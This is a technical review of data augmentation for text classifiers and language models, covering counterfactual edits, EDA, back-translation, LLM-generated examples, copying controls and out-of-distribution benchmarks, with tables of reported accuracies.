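### Reversing the label on purpose

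Counterfactual augmentation deliberately edits an example so that its correct label changes, then records the new label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) asked crowd workers to reverse the verdict of film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Some workers changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Others put quotation marks around words of praise to make them sarcastic. Each edit took about five minutes, and the researchers read every edit and rejected roughly 2%.

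The method is meant to remove misleading clues. Suppose most reviews of horror films in the training set are unfavourable, so a classifier learns to treat the word "horror" as a sign of an unfavourable review. An edit that reverses the verdict leaves "horror" in place, so the word now appears in both a favourable and an unfavourable version of the review. Across all the pairs, exactly half the reviews containing an unedited word are favourable, whatever the share was before.

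Kaushik and colleagues compared 3,400 original reviews with 1,700 originals plus their 1,700 edited versions:

| Test data | Recurrent network, originals → with edits | BERT, originals → with edits |
|---|---|---|
| Original film reviews | 80.4% → 81.5% | 90.2% → 88.5% |
| Amazon reviews | 65.9% → 82.7% | 80.0% → 85.1% |
| Twitter messages | 55.3% → 68.7% | 79.3% → 82.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 78.0% → 86.2% | 85.3% → 89.4% |

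BERT became less accurate on familiar reviews but more accurate on all three other sources, which is good evidence of effective robustness. However, a recurrent network with pretrained word representations gained 5 points on Yelp but changed by less than a point on Amazon and Twitter. The comparison also matched the number of reviews without matching the cost of obtaining them. The researchers had 19,000 labelled originals that needed no editing, but used only 3,400 of them for the comparison on other domains.

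### When the edits cover too few clues

In natural language inference, edited examples had no advantage over the same number of original ones. In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020) trained RoBERTa on examples from SNLI, which is based on descriptions of scenes, and tested it on the more varied genres of MNLI. Adding 6,600 edited examples to 1,700 originals improved accuracy, but training on 8,300 originals worked just as well. The set with edited examples was also less varied, with 42,500 distinct four-word sequences compared with 60,200 in the set of originals.

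*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Joshi and He, 2021) offers an explanation. Suppose a text describes two children eating pizza, and editors create contradictions only by changing "eating" to "drinking". The word "two" then appears equally often with both labels, so the model learns to ignore numbers, just as the review classifier learned to ignore "horror". It will miss the contradiction when a sentence mentions three children instead. Joshi and He proved for a simplified linear model that such incomplete edits can be worse than no augmentation, unless the edited features carry most of the useful information.

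They tested this by training RoBERTa on 1,400 SNLI examples at a time. The edited sets contained 700 originals and 700 edits of one kind:

| Training data | Test: replaced words | Test: inserted words | Test: changed negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 75.2% | 74.9% | 69.3% |
| With replaced words | 79.7% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
| With inserted words | 67.8% | 79.3% | 55.0% |

Training on each kind of edit improved performance on tests of that kind and hurt performance on the other two. Accuracy on MNLI rose when the researchers included more kinds of edit without increasing the number of examples. But in a comparison of equal-sized training sets, counterfactual training raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI only from 59.7% to 60.2% and lowered RoBERTa's from 73.8% to 70.0%.

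Counterfactual data can also teach a false rule even when every label is correct. People often create a contradiction by adding "not", which strengthens the link between negation and contradiction. Accuracy fell from 63.3% to 55.7% on MNLI examples that contain a negation but no contradiction. Huang and colleagues found a similar loss on a test that adds "and false is not true" to every statement without changing the answer.

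More varied edits may help. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) used a language model to make larger changes, which improved sentiment classification on other domains and in some settings worked better than human edits. Poor edits can do harm, though: in *Macro* (2026), counterfactuals from a weaker generator lowered accuracy on two ordinary test sets by 0.8% and 2.2%. Tests on other edited sentences are weaker evidence about natural shift. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) found that counterfactual training generally improved results on human-edited texts in one of its collections, but training on edited texts had prepared the models for that kind of test.

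### SALAD

SALAD trains a classifier on copies that keep the label together with copies that reverse it:

1. Remove all words of one type, such as verbs, from the training texts and measure how much a trained classifier's accuracy drops. If it drops by less than a set threshold, treat that type as irrelevant to the label.
2. Make a positive copy of each text by replacing some irrelevant words with a marker for an unknown word. The label stays the same.
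3. Make a negative copy by asking GPT-4o-mini to reverse the label with small changes to the relevant words.
4. Train the classifier to predict labels and to place each original closer to its positive copy than to its negative one.

For a single example, the loss is

L = (1 − λ) · L_CE + λ · max(0, d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻) + α)

L_CE is the ordinary classification loss, x⁺ and x⁻ are the positive and negative copies, and d is the distance between the model's representations of two texts. The weight λ balances the two parts of the loss, and α is the required margin. If α = 1, and the positive copy is 0.4 from the original and the negative copy 0.9, the second part is 0.5. It falls to zero once the negative copy is at least 1 further from the original than the positive copy is.

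Bae and colleagues fine-tuned a large RoBERTa model on about 1,700 film reviews or inference examples. The sentiment column for other sources averages results on Yelp, food reviews, tweets and SST-2, a set of short film review excerpts. The MNLI column averages results on two sets of hard examples.

| Training method | Film reviews | Other sentiment sources | SNLI | Hard MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
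| Originals only | 94.1% | 85.6% | 87.5% | 73.6% |
| EDA | 93.6% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 71.0% |
| SSMBA | 93.6% | 90.0% | 87.2% | 72.5% |
| Language model paraphrases | 93.4% | 89.6% | 86.9% | 74.0% |
| Human counterfactuals | 93.2% | 88.9% | 88.3% | 71.6% |
| SALAD | 93.8% | 92.2% | 88.4% | 74.5% |

SALAD improved sentiment accuracy on other sources by 6.5 points, but EDA's random edits, which don't reverse any labels, improved it by 4.8, about three quarters as much. Nearly all of SALAD's improvement came from the short excerpts (79.4% to 92.7%) and tweets (73.0% to 85.4%), while accuracy on Yelp and food reviews changed by less than half a point. On natural language inference, SALAD gained about as much on SNLI as on MNLI, so there is little sign of effective robustness.

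In a third task, detecting sexism, accuracy rose from 81.0% to 83.4% on an out-of-distribution set and from 49.2% to 88.5% on sentences that people had edited to remove the sexism. Testing only on such edits would greatly exaggerate the benefit for naturally occurring text.

On the inference dataset MNLI, training on the counterfactual sentences without the positive copies or the distance term gave 68.8%, almost 5 points below training on the originals alone. The full method gave 74.5% with SALAD's own positive copies and 73.8% with copies made by EDA. The researchers report no run with positive copies alone, so it is unclear how much the counterfactuals contributed to the full method's result.

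Nobody checked SALAD's generated labels, and the edits were not always minimal. One edit changed a film's description from "Long, boring, blasphemous" to "Short, exciting, delightful", which also links length to quality. But checking labels does not guarantee better training data. DISCO also generates counterfactuals and filters them with a teacher model (*COFFEQA*, 2026), yet in Bae's comparison it averaged 68.0% on hard MNLI, below every other method in the table.

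## Whether text augmentation still helps pretrained transformers

A correctly labelled copy helps only if it adds something the model did not learn in pretraining. Much of the evidence for word edits comes from recurrent and convolutional networks trained on a few thousand sentences, which may not have included a given synonym or unusual word order. Developers now usually start from a pretrained Transformer.

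### EDA and back-translation on three pretrained models

Longpre, Wang and DuBois, in *How Effective is Task-Agnostic Data Augmentation for Pretrained Transformers?* (2020), tested EDA and back-translation on the base versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa (108 to 125 million parameters). They used two datasets for film review sentiment and one each for subjectivity, question type, sentence similarity and natural language inference (MNLI). The training sets had 500, 1,000, 2,000 or 3,000 examples, or all those available, up to about 8,700. They also improved EDA slightly by requiring synonyms to be the same part of speech as the words they replaced, so that "back the government" could not become "rear the government".

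An augmented model can look better simply because researchers tuned it more carefully than the baseline. Longpre, Wang and DuBois therefore followed the same procedure for EDA, back-translation and no augmentation:

1. Draw 30 random combinations of learning rate, dropout (a standard regulariser) and number of training passes. For the augmented models, also vary the number of new examples from half to twice the number of originals.
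2. Train three times with each combination and choose the one with the best average accuracy on validation data.
3. Train 20 times with that combination, keep the 10 runs that do best on the validation data, and average their test accuracy.

The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the better of the two augmentations. The figures for older networks are Wei and Zou's results for EDA alone on five datasets, three of which are among the six here.

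| Model | 500 examples | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (LSTM) | +3.8 | – | +0.7 | – | +0.9 |
| Convolutional network | +2.1 | – | +0.8 | – | +0.5 |
| BERT | +1.1 | +1.2 | +0.8 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| XLNet | +0.6 | 0.0 | +0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RoBERTa | −0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | +0.3 | 0.0 |

Averages recomputed from the paper's accuracies for each dataset differ slightly at 500 examples (+1.3 for BERT and −0.4 for RoBERTa) but show the same pattern. BERT gained most on MNLI, where back-translation raised its accuracy from 54.2% to 58.2% with 1,000 examples. RoBERTa's loss at 500 examples also comes from MNLI, where its accuracy varied widely between training runs, since its changes on the other five datasets cancel out.

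Other changes raised accuracy much more than augmentation did. With 500 examples and no augmentation, switching from BERT to RoBERTa raised average accuracy from 78.8% to 83.9%. Adding another 500 real examples raised BERT's accuracy to 82.3%.

The comparison slightly favours augmentation because taking the better of two methods gives it two chances to beat the baseline. The paper's description of its significance tests is confusing, but on the most consistent reading, augmentation did not significantly improve results in 43% of comparisons for BERT, 85% for XLNet and 87% for RoBERTa. In 28% of comparisons, RoBERTa was significantly better without augmentation.

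### Whether pretraining supplies the same variety

Longpre, Wang and DuBois suggest that pretraining already provides the linguistic variety that augmentation is meant to add. EDA and back-translation expose a classifier to other words and sentence structures, but a large enough pretraining corpus contains most of these. This fits the results, since BERT had the least pretraining of the three models and gained the most from augmentation.

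To test this idea, they selected film reviews that a recurrent network classified correctly only with augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. Many had unusual wording, such as "wishy-washy" or "wanker goths are on the loose!" A hundred of these reviews contained 206 words that appeared in no other review, compared with an average of 116 for a hundred random ones. Augmentation and pretraining therefore both seem to help with rare words.

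This evidence is suggestive at best. Only 34% of the selected reviews were favourable, compared with half of all reviews, so they differed in more than vocabulary. The three models also differ in both how and how much they were pretrained. A stronger test would be to pretrain the same model on different amounts of text and augment the fine-tuning data for each version.

A shortage of errors to correct doesn't seem to explain why augmentation helps pretrained models less. With 500 examples, BERT got 21% of answers wrong, close to the 23% for Wei and Zou's networks on somewhat different tasks. Augmentation removed about 5% of BERT's errors and 13% of theirs.

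### The copying control

Piedboeuf and Langlais (2024), in *On Evaluation Protocols for Data Augmentation in a Limited Data Scenario*, propose that earlier studies also found gains because the augmented models trained for longer. A classifier that makes eight passes over 10 sentences, in batches of 10, updates its weights 8 times. With ten altered copies of each sentence added, each pass covers 110 sentences, and the classifier makes 88 updates. If 8 updates are too few, the augmented classifier will do better almost regardless of what the copies contain.

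Their control adds exact copies of the original sentences. This provides the extra updates without any new text, and so divides the gain from augmentation into two parts:

augmented − baseline = (augmented − copied) + (copied − baseline)

The difference between the augmented and copied conditions is the effect of altering the text, and the difference between the copied condition and the baseline is the effect of training for longer.

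Piedboeuf and Langlais fine-tuned BERT on five tasks with short texts: film review sentiment, question type, spoken-style commands, and two versions of irony detection in tweets. They tuned the learning rate before adding any augmentation, and stopped training only after 50 passes without improvement on validation data, compared with 5 to 20 in their earlier work. Better training alone raised BERT's accuracy on film reviews from the 52.9% in earlier papers to 60.6%.

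These are averages over the five tasks and 15 runs, using accuracy for tasks with two categories and F1 for the others:

| Added to the training set | 10 examples | 20 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1 | 56.6 | 75.8 | 77.4 |
| Exact copies | 51.0 | 57.6 | 75.4 | 77.5 |
| EDA | 50.9 | 57.8 | 75.2 | 77.6 |
| Back-translation | 48.8 | 57.4 | 75.1 | 77.3 |
| Paraphrases by GPT-3.5 | 51.7 | 55.9 | 75.5 | 77.8 |
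| New examples by GPT-3.5, from a description | 57.3 | 59.2 | 74.3 | 76.6 |
| New examples by GPT-3.5, also given three real ones | 60.7 | 61.5 | 74.5 | 77.0 |
| Real examples | 66.1 | 70.7 | 77.2 | 79.1 |

With 10 examples, the baseline, exact copies and EDA scored within 0.2 points of each other. Once the baseline had trained for long enough, repeating the sentences or editing their words did not improve the results.

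Comparing augmentation with exact copies of the training data is most informative when training is short. In another experiment, Piedboeuf and Langlais moved all the validation data into the training set and trained for only four to eight passes. BERT averaged 75.8 without augmentation, 77.8 with EDA and 78.6 with exact copies. Without the copies for comparison, EDA's 2-point gain would have seemed to come from editing the sentences, but repeating them unchanged worked slightly better.

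Too little training may also have affected Wei and Zou's original results, since they stopped after three passes without improvement. Some of the apparent regularisation could be the effect of extra training, although Piedboeuf and Langlais tested only BERT and not the older networks. Too little training is less likely to explain the gain of about a point that Longpre, Wang and DuBois found for BERT, because their search could choose up to 100 passes.

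Both studies tested only classification, with fairly small models and test sets from the same source as the training data. Adding typing errors might work much better than copying on misspelled text, even if it works no better on clean text. SSMBA also improved RoBERTa's results on unfamiliar genres of MNLI, so these negative results may not hold under distribution shift.

### New examples written by a language model

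The large gains in the table came from generating new examples. The researchers described the dataset and the category to GPT-3.5, gave it three real examples and asked for ten more. With 10 starting examples, the generated examples gave 64% of the improvement that real data did. With 20, they gave 35%, and with 500 they lowered the average by 1.3 points.

With 10 film reviews, new examples from GPT-3.5 raised BERT's accuracy from 62.4% to 87.7%, the same as with 500 real reviews. The benefit probably comes from GPT-3.5's own training data. Unlike a paraphrase, which keeps the content of the original review, a new review can praise the acting or criticise the plot in words that none of the 10 originals contain. The choice of generator also mattered, as Llama 2 raised the average over all five tasks only to 54.0 with the same prompts.

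Generation also depends on how well the language model can distinguish the categories. Accuracy on the two-category irony task fell from 54.1% to 49.2% with the three-example prompt. When the researchers gave GPT-3.5 only a description and asked for tweets that were not ironic, one result included the ironic words "I absolutely love it when my phone battery dies". Training on that tweet as a non-ironic example teaches the classifier the wrong label.

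*SynSym* (2026) reports a similar contrast between new and rewritten text on three datasets of posts and other writing about psychiatric symptoms. Newly generated examples improved results on all three. Back-translation improved results modestly on one and lowered them on the other two. The researchers attribute one drop to amplified labelling errors and the other to distorted figurative language.

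### Repeating real sentences in a 2026 benchmark

Inoshita (2026), in *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity*, compared eleven augmentation methods on DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, using 5,000 training examples. One of them, EmbSMOTE, picks a point between the embeddings of two sentences in the same category and returns the real training sentence closest to it. It therefore adds no new text. Only 58% to 61% of the sentences it returned were unique. Drawing 5,000 sentences at random, with repeats allowed, would give

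1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^5,000 ≈ 63%

so EmbSMOTE is close to a copying control. These are some of the F1 scores, averaged so that every category counts equally:

| Added to the training set | Film reviews | 13 emotions | 28 emotions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 87.4 | 46.0 | 18.2 |
| Repeated real sentences (EmbSMOTE) | 87.2 | 59.7 | 29.2 |
| Random punctuation | 87.1 | 59.6 | 28.4 |
| Back-translation | 87.6 | 59.5 | 27.7 |
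| Paraphrases by Llama 3.1 | 87.9 | 55.7 | 23.7 |
| New examples by Llama 3.1, from the label | 87.2 | 52.2 | 23.2 |

Inoshita concludes that augmentation works when the added sentences preserve the structure of each category. More training could be a simpler explanation for much of the gain. Every classifier made three passes over its data, so those with added sentences had about twice as many updates as the one without. Training the classifier without added sentences for six passes would have tested this.

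Extra training cannot explain why generated text did worse than repeated text, because both gave the classifier about the same number of updates. Inoshita suspects that some generated sentences did not fit their labels. The quality of the generator evidently mattered. On the 28 emotions, a more elaborate generation method scored 22.9 with Llama 3.1 and 28.1 with Qwen3, a newer model of the same size. The Qwen3 score was not significantly different from EmbSMOTE's.

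With less data, that method scored slightly higher than EmbSMOTE on the 13 emotions even with Llama 3.1, at 7.9 against 7.4 with 500 examples and 20.0 against 18.4 with 1,000. These differences are smaller than the variation between runs, and the low scores suggest that three passes had barely trained the classifiers.

### Fine-tuning larger language models

Repetition can matter even more in models with billions of parameters. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) trained models on worked solutions to mathematics, programming and other problems, varying the number of different examples but keeping the number of updates at 51,200. On difficult mathematics and science questions, Olmo3-7B averaged 17% after one pass over 51,200 examples and 38% after 128 passes over 400.

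Part of the improvement came from learning to finish an answer. The model completed 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32. The best amount of repetition also depended on the model. Qwen3-4B rose from 8% after one pass to 29% after eight, then fell to 12% after 128, with the same number of updates each time.

O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found much less benefit from repetition on data from four business customers. After about two passes, validation loss rose, judged output quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the loss in every experiment with Qwen3 models of 4 to 14 billion parameters.

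These results make the copying control more important for larger models, since repetition alone can greatly improve or harm performance. If exact copies cause over-fitting after two passes, altered copies might delay it, but neither study tested them. The closest direct evidence is Tao and colleagues' experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, in which noisy training examples improved accuracy on misspelled film reviews, though the training noise matched the noise in the test.

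The distinction between repeated and new text also applies to translation. *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation* (2026) fine-tuned Google's Gemini for languages with very little text, using synthetic sentences based on grammar books. For Kalamang, the best of many configurations raised the translation score by 8.8 points, so a developer who could not test them all should expect a smaller gain. For Mandan, 84% of configurations did worse than fine-tuning on sentences extracted from the books.

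### Few labels, unlabelled text and unfamiliar domains

Augmentation is most useful when labelled examples are very scarce, as Cegin and colleagues found for language model paraphrases. Even then, paraphrases improved on word insertion least for RoBERTa, the most accurate of their three classifiers in about 80% of cases. This fits the idea that augmentation helps less when a model has had more pretraining.

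Generating examples may help most where labelled text is hard to obtain. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared training on generated text with training on real text in 11 languages. The performance gap was as small as 5% in some settings. The strongest results came from giving the generator examples in the target language and having a language model revise its output.

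Unlabelled text can also help when labels are few. Consistency training on unlabelled reviews improved BERT far more than EDA or back-translation did in ordinary fine-tuning. Longpre, Wang and DuBois accept that consistency training helps but doubt that the gain depends on the particular augmentation, and Lowell's success with random word replacement supports their doubt.

They also expect augmentation to help on a new domain only if the pretraining text contains little from that domain and the alterations supply what is missing. This could explain why back-translation failed to help question answering on new domains in Longpre's earlier study, whose training passages came largely from Wikipedia and other sources common in pretraining data. Swiss German is a more promising case because standard German pretraining text presumably contains little of it, and random spelling changes removed most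 of a German BERT's errors on Swiss German user requests.

Augmentation does not always help, even when training data is scarce. In *When Does Data Augmentation Help?*, Adjovi, Eiselen and Mitra (2026) added about 500 sentences to training sets in Fongbe, a language spoken mainly in Benin. Examples written by Gemini 2.5 Flash lowered F1 for finding names from 84.2 to 82.4, while back-translation left it unchanged. For labelling parts of speech, Gemini's examples raised accuracy by 0.33 points and back-translation lowered it by 0.35. These part-of-speech changes may be noise, since F1 for finding names in Hausa moved by 0.24 points when Gemini supplied only two usable sentences. The researchers also froze the pretrained encoder and trained only the classifier on top, so the new sentences could not improve the encoder's representation of Fongbe, where a shortage of pretraining text would matter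 most.

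## Pretraining and augmentation as sources of out-of-distribution accuracy in language models

In equal-budget comparisons, word edits and back-translation gave pretrained models little benefit, but the test text came from the same sources as the training text. Pretraining could also make augmentation unnecessary under a natural shift if the pretraining data already included text similar to what the model processes in use. The evidence depends heavily on how large a shift the researchers chose.

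### Shifts between genres and sources

Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, created shifts by splitting datasets according to category or source, or by pairing two similar ones:

| Task | What differs between training and test |
|---|---|
| Film reviews | Short excerpts by critics, or full reviews by ordinary viewers |
| Restaurant reviews | American, Chinese, Italian or Japanese food |
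| Product reviews | Five kinds of clothing, films, or music |
| Sentence similarity | News and headlines, or captions of videos and pictures |
| Reading comprehension | Articles from CNN or the Daily Mail |
| Natural language inference (MNLI) | Telephone calls, face-to-face talk, or letters |

On sentence similarity, the score of a recurrent network (LSTM) fell by over 35% on unfamiliar text, while RoBERTa's rose slightly. A BERT model fine-tuned on telephone transcripts was 81.4% accurate on telephone transcripts, 82.3% on letters and 80.8% on face-to-face conversation. The result on letters is encouraging because letters differ from phone calls in register, but the shift may still have reduced accuracy. If letters are simply easier, a model trained on letters might have scored higher on them.

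Increasing the size of BERT and ALBERT, a related model, did not reduce how much performance they lost on unfamiliar text. RoBERTa was more robust than the large BERT, which Hendrycks and colleagues attribute to larger and more diverse pretraining data. The two models also differ in how they were pretrained, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity. The quantity of data alone is a poor explanation, since BERT was trained on about 3 billion tokens and the GloVe word vectors in some of the weaker models on about 840 billion. However, GloVe provides only one fixed vector per word, whereas BERT provides a whole network trained to interpret words in context.

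### BOSS and its harder shifts

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, object that such shifts are too mild. They trained T5-large, a pretrained Transformer, on Amazon reviews. Its accuracy was 90.9% on Amazon reviews, 92.7% on IMDb film reviews and only 49.9% on tweets. The IMDb task is easier than the Amazon one because it has two categories instead of three.

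Their benchmark, BOSS, follows three selection rules:

1. The training dataset must be large and varied.
2. The test datasets must come from different sources, with at most one per source, and have little similarity in meaning to the others. The researchers measure similarity by averaging the embeddings of each dataset and comparing the averages.
3. Among the remaining candidates, they prefer the dataset on which the trained model's score falls most.

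This gives 20 datasets:

| Task | Training data | Out-of-distribution tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews | DynaSent, tweets (SemEval), film review excerpts (SST) |
| Toxicity | Civil Comments | AdvCivil, Implicit Hate, ToxiGen |
| Inference | MNLI | ANLI, ContractNLI, WANLI |
| Finding names | Wikipedia (Few-NERD) | Reuters news, legal text, social media |
| Question answering | Wikipedia (SQuAD) | AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA |

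The benchmark is harder, but six of its fifteen tests do not use natural shifts. DynaSent, AdvCivil, ANLI and AdversarialQA contain examples designed to fool models, and GPT-3 wrote the texts in ToxiGen and WANLI. Choosing datasets by the size of the performance drop may also favour those whose annotators applied the labels differently, and changing the training text would not correct this difference in labelling.

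Yuan and colleagues then varied model size, training steps, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters, and compared scores on familiar and unfamiliar data. They found three patterns:

- For sentiment, finding names and most toxicity tests, the two scores rose together along a straight line. The unfamiliar score rose more slowly, so the gap widened as models improved.
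- For question answering, the unfamiliar score rose slowly at first and then much faster. The researchers suggest that models learn misleading shortcuts before they learn the task.
- For inference, the unfamiliar score first fell and then rose. A model may initially rely on word overlap between the two sentences, which works on MNLI and fails elsewhere.

AdvCivil fitted none of these patterns, because models that did better on ordinary comments did worse on it. These results make effective robustness harder to measure, because when the curve is V-shaped, an intervention that lowers out-of-distribution accuracy may only have moved the model along that curve.

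### Five methods against plain fine-tuning

Yuan and colleagues compared plain fine-tuning with five methods. EDA makes random word edits. FreeLB adds small changes to the word embeddings, chosen to make the example harder. Focal loss gives difficult examples more weight, and label smoothing trains the model to be slightly less certain of the correct label. The fifth method is an ensemble designed to reduce reliance on known biases in the data. None gave a consistent improvement. These are the accuracies for the two methods that alter the input:

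| Test data | Plain fine-tuning | EDA | FreeLB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (in-distribution) | 90.9% | 91.7% | 91.4% |
| DynaSent | 47.4% | 46.4% | 47.9% |
| Tweets | 49.9% | 48.0% | 47.9% |
| Film review excerpts | 75.2% | 75.8% | 76.7% |
| MNLI (in-distribution) | 89.4% | 65.6% | 89.8% |
| ANLI | 36.2% | 34.5% | 36.1% |
| ContractNLI | 37.1% | 46.3% | 40.9% |
| WANLI | 63.3% | 46.4% | 63.6% |

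EDA's apparent gain on ContractNLI probably comes from giving nearly every contract the same answer. Two models that had no fine-tuning on the task both scored 46.29%, which suggests that they did this, and EDA scored 46.25%. EDA's accuracy on MNLI had also collapsed, which makes the same failure more likely.

Other figures are also questionable. EDA's four toxicity scores match those of plain fine-tuning to two decimal places, which is very unlikely for a separately trained model. The baseline's sentiment scores are identical to those reported elsewhere in the paper for T5-large, although the methods were reportedly applied to the smaller T5-base. If the baseline really was T5-large, the comparison was unfair to all five methods.

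BOSS therefore adds only a little to the evidence on augmentation. It did not test SSMBA or back-translation, and its only text-editing method was EDA, which had already lowered accuracy on other domains in the SSMBA experiments.

### Wrong training labels

Mishra, Sachdeva and Baral (2022) report in *Pretrained Transformers Do not Always Improve Robustness* that pretrained Transformers are less robust to "noisy data" than some older models. The noise is wrong training labels, not misspelled or unfamiliar text. The researchers reversed the labels of 30% to 90% of the film reviews in the training set and left the evaluation set unchanged.

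With 30% of labels reversed, the best accuracy fell from 94.3% to 80.4% among Transformers and from 86.3% to 82.9% among LSTMs. The ranking is uncertain because another table in the same paper lists RoBERTa at 88.7% for the same noise level, above every older model. But the Transformers lost more accuracy than the LSTMs in both tables.

This matters for augmentation because editing an example can change its correct label. Pretraining does not make the resulting label errors harmless, but a 30% error rate is far above the rate in Kovatchev's experiment, where BERT improved despite some wrong labels.

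### Pretraining as learning from corrupted text

Pretraining and augmentation are less separate than these comparisons suggest. BERT learns by reconstructing damaged sentences, and SSMBA borrows its recipe for damaging them. If x is the original text, x̃ the corrupted copy and M the set of chosen positions, training minimises

E[−Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃)], summed over the positions i in M

In pretraining, the correct answer at each position is the original word, so corrupting the text cannot produce a wrong label. Pretraining also corrupts text on thousands of subjects, whereas altering 500 film reviews produces only close variants of those reviews.

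Corruption is not essential, though. GPT-style models learn to predict the next word of undamaged text, and they too can do well on unfamiliar data. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested what corruption adds to this kind of training when text is scarce. They trained a model with 150 million parameters on 75 million tokens of web text, about a fortieth of the usual recommendation, and repeated the text for at least 100 passes in most runs. For each token xₜ, the program draws a number uₜ between 0 and 1:

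x̃ₜ = a mask, if uₜ < α_m
x̃ₜ = a random token, if α_m ≤ uₜ < α_m + α_r
x̃ₜ = xₜ, otherwise

The model still has to predict the original tokens. The researchers also tried reversing half the texts, and sometimes asking for a token further ahead than the next one. Lower loss means better prediction of held-out text:

| Change during training | Lowest loss | Passes needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
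| 15% masked | 3.910 | 28 |
| 5% random tokens | 3.912 | 20 |
| 15% random tokens | 3.841 | 28 |
| 30% random tokens | 3.865 | 44 |
| Half the texts reversed | 3.910 | 32 |
| 5% random tokens, reversal and later targets | 3.805 | 68 |

Without augmentation, the loss rose after the sixteenth pass because the model had begun to memorise. Replacing 15% of tokens with random ones cut perplexity from about 55 to 47. Chen and colleagues suggest that random tokens work better than masks because the model has to identify which words are wrong. More noise did not always help, since combining 15% random tokens with later targets gave a loss of 3.995 before the final stage of training, almost as high as with no augmentation.

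The held-out text came from the same web collection as the training text, so the experiment shows regularisation, not robustness to shift. Average accuracy on five general tests rose from 41.0% to 42.5% with 15% random tokens, but scores on such tests are noisy for a model this small. The benefit would probably shrink with more training data, as the benefit of masking spectrograms did in Apple's experiments.

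### Prompting and fine-tuning on new domains

Large language models can classify text without fine-tuning. In BOSS, GPT-3.5 was less accurate than the fine-tuned model on Amazon reviews (85.6% against 90.9%) but more accurate on tweets (68.3% against 49.9%). The fine-tuned model was better at finding names, even in text from sources it was not trained on.

Piccolo, De Nicolò and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models for Multilingual Emotion Classification*, repeated this comparison with GPT-6 Luna, a current OpenAI model. The task was to label social media posts in five languages with one of four emotions. The two smaller models, tabularisai and XLM-EMO, had already been trained on emotions, and the researchers fine-tuned them further on individual datasets. The scores are F1, with every emotion counting equally:

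| Method | tabularisai, ten datasets | XLM-EMO, eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on the dataset used for testing | 71.7 | 69.0 |
| Fine-tuned on another dataset | 55.3 | 59.6 |
| Used without further fine-tuning | 52.5 | 61.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna on the same datasets, prompted | 70.6 | 68.0 |

Prompting came within about a point of fine-tuning on matching data and far outperformed fine-tuning on mismatched data. Fine-tuning XLM-EMO on another emotion dataset lowered its score, so a narrow training set can damage abilities a model already has. Augmentation would have to add about 15 points to close the gap in the tabularisai column, far more than the one or two that SSMBA added on other domains.

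The averages combine very different results on individual datasets. GPT-6 Luna scored 85.4 on German Reddit posts, compared with 71.2 for the fine-tuned tabularisai model. On GoEmotions, which has nearly six times as many training texts as any of the other datasets, GPT-6 Luna scored 56.3 and the tabularisai model scored 77.8. *Towards Reliable Multilingual LLMs-as-a-Judge* (2026), which studies models that grade other models' answers, also concludes that prompting is preferable to fine-tuning on data from another domain.

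Fine-tuning on several sources can reverse this result. In *From Specialization to Generalization* (2026), a language model fine-tuned on several hate speech datasets generally did better on a dataset left out of training than prompting alone did. Variety in the labelled data evidently helps in this task, as it did in question answering.

Prompted models often fail because they lack information about how the annotators used a label. In *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each possible answer, on the test sets of published papers. With only a prompt, Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets. They attribute 18 of the 34 shortfalls to an unstated convention. In one dataset, for example, annotators used "Incitement to Violence" for posts that promoted hate groups, even where the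 posts did not call for violence.

Labelled examples can reveal such a rule, but rewording the training texts cannot. With 500 training labels, fine-tuned models such as RoBERTa closed a median of 59% of the gap between the prompted model and the published method. Better questions and calibration closed 72%, and fine-tuning Qwen3.8-27B, a large open model, closed 97%.

### Dialects and new users

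Dialects still lower the accuracy of large language models. Painter, Srirag and colleagues (2026), in *DiaLLM*, tested three open models on GLUE, a set of language understanding tasks, and on VALUE, which rewrites those tasks in African American English. They then continued pretraining on about 20 million tokens from 18 varieties of English. After that, they fine-tuned the models either on ordinary instructions and answers or on answers that a program had rewritten with the grammar of a particular dialect. Each cell gives the GLUE score, then the VALUE score:

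| Training | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 / 56.1 | 52.9 / 43.2 | 62.8 / 52.8 |
| Varieties of English | 59.1 / 50.3 | 46.6 / 38.8 | 50.6 / 42.3 |
| The same, then ordinary answers | 64.0 / 65.6 | 49.3 / 43.8 | 50.8 / 43.7 |
| The same, then Indian English answers | 62.7 / 52.9 | 54.3 / 48.3 | 57.2 / 50.2 |

The original models scored about 10 to 12 points lower on the African American English version. More varied text did not help by itself, perhaps because continued training on 20 million tokens reduced the models' general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning then removed the gap for Qwen, but Gemma remained well below its original scores.

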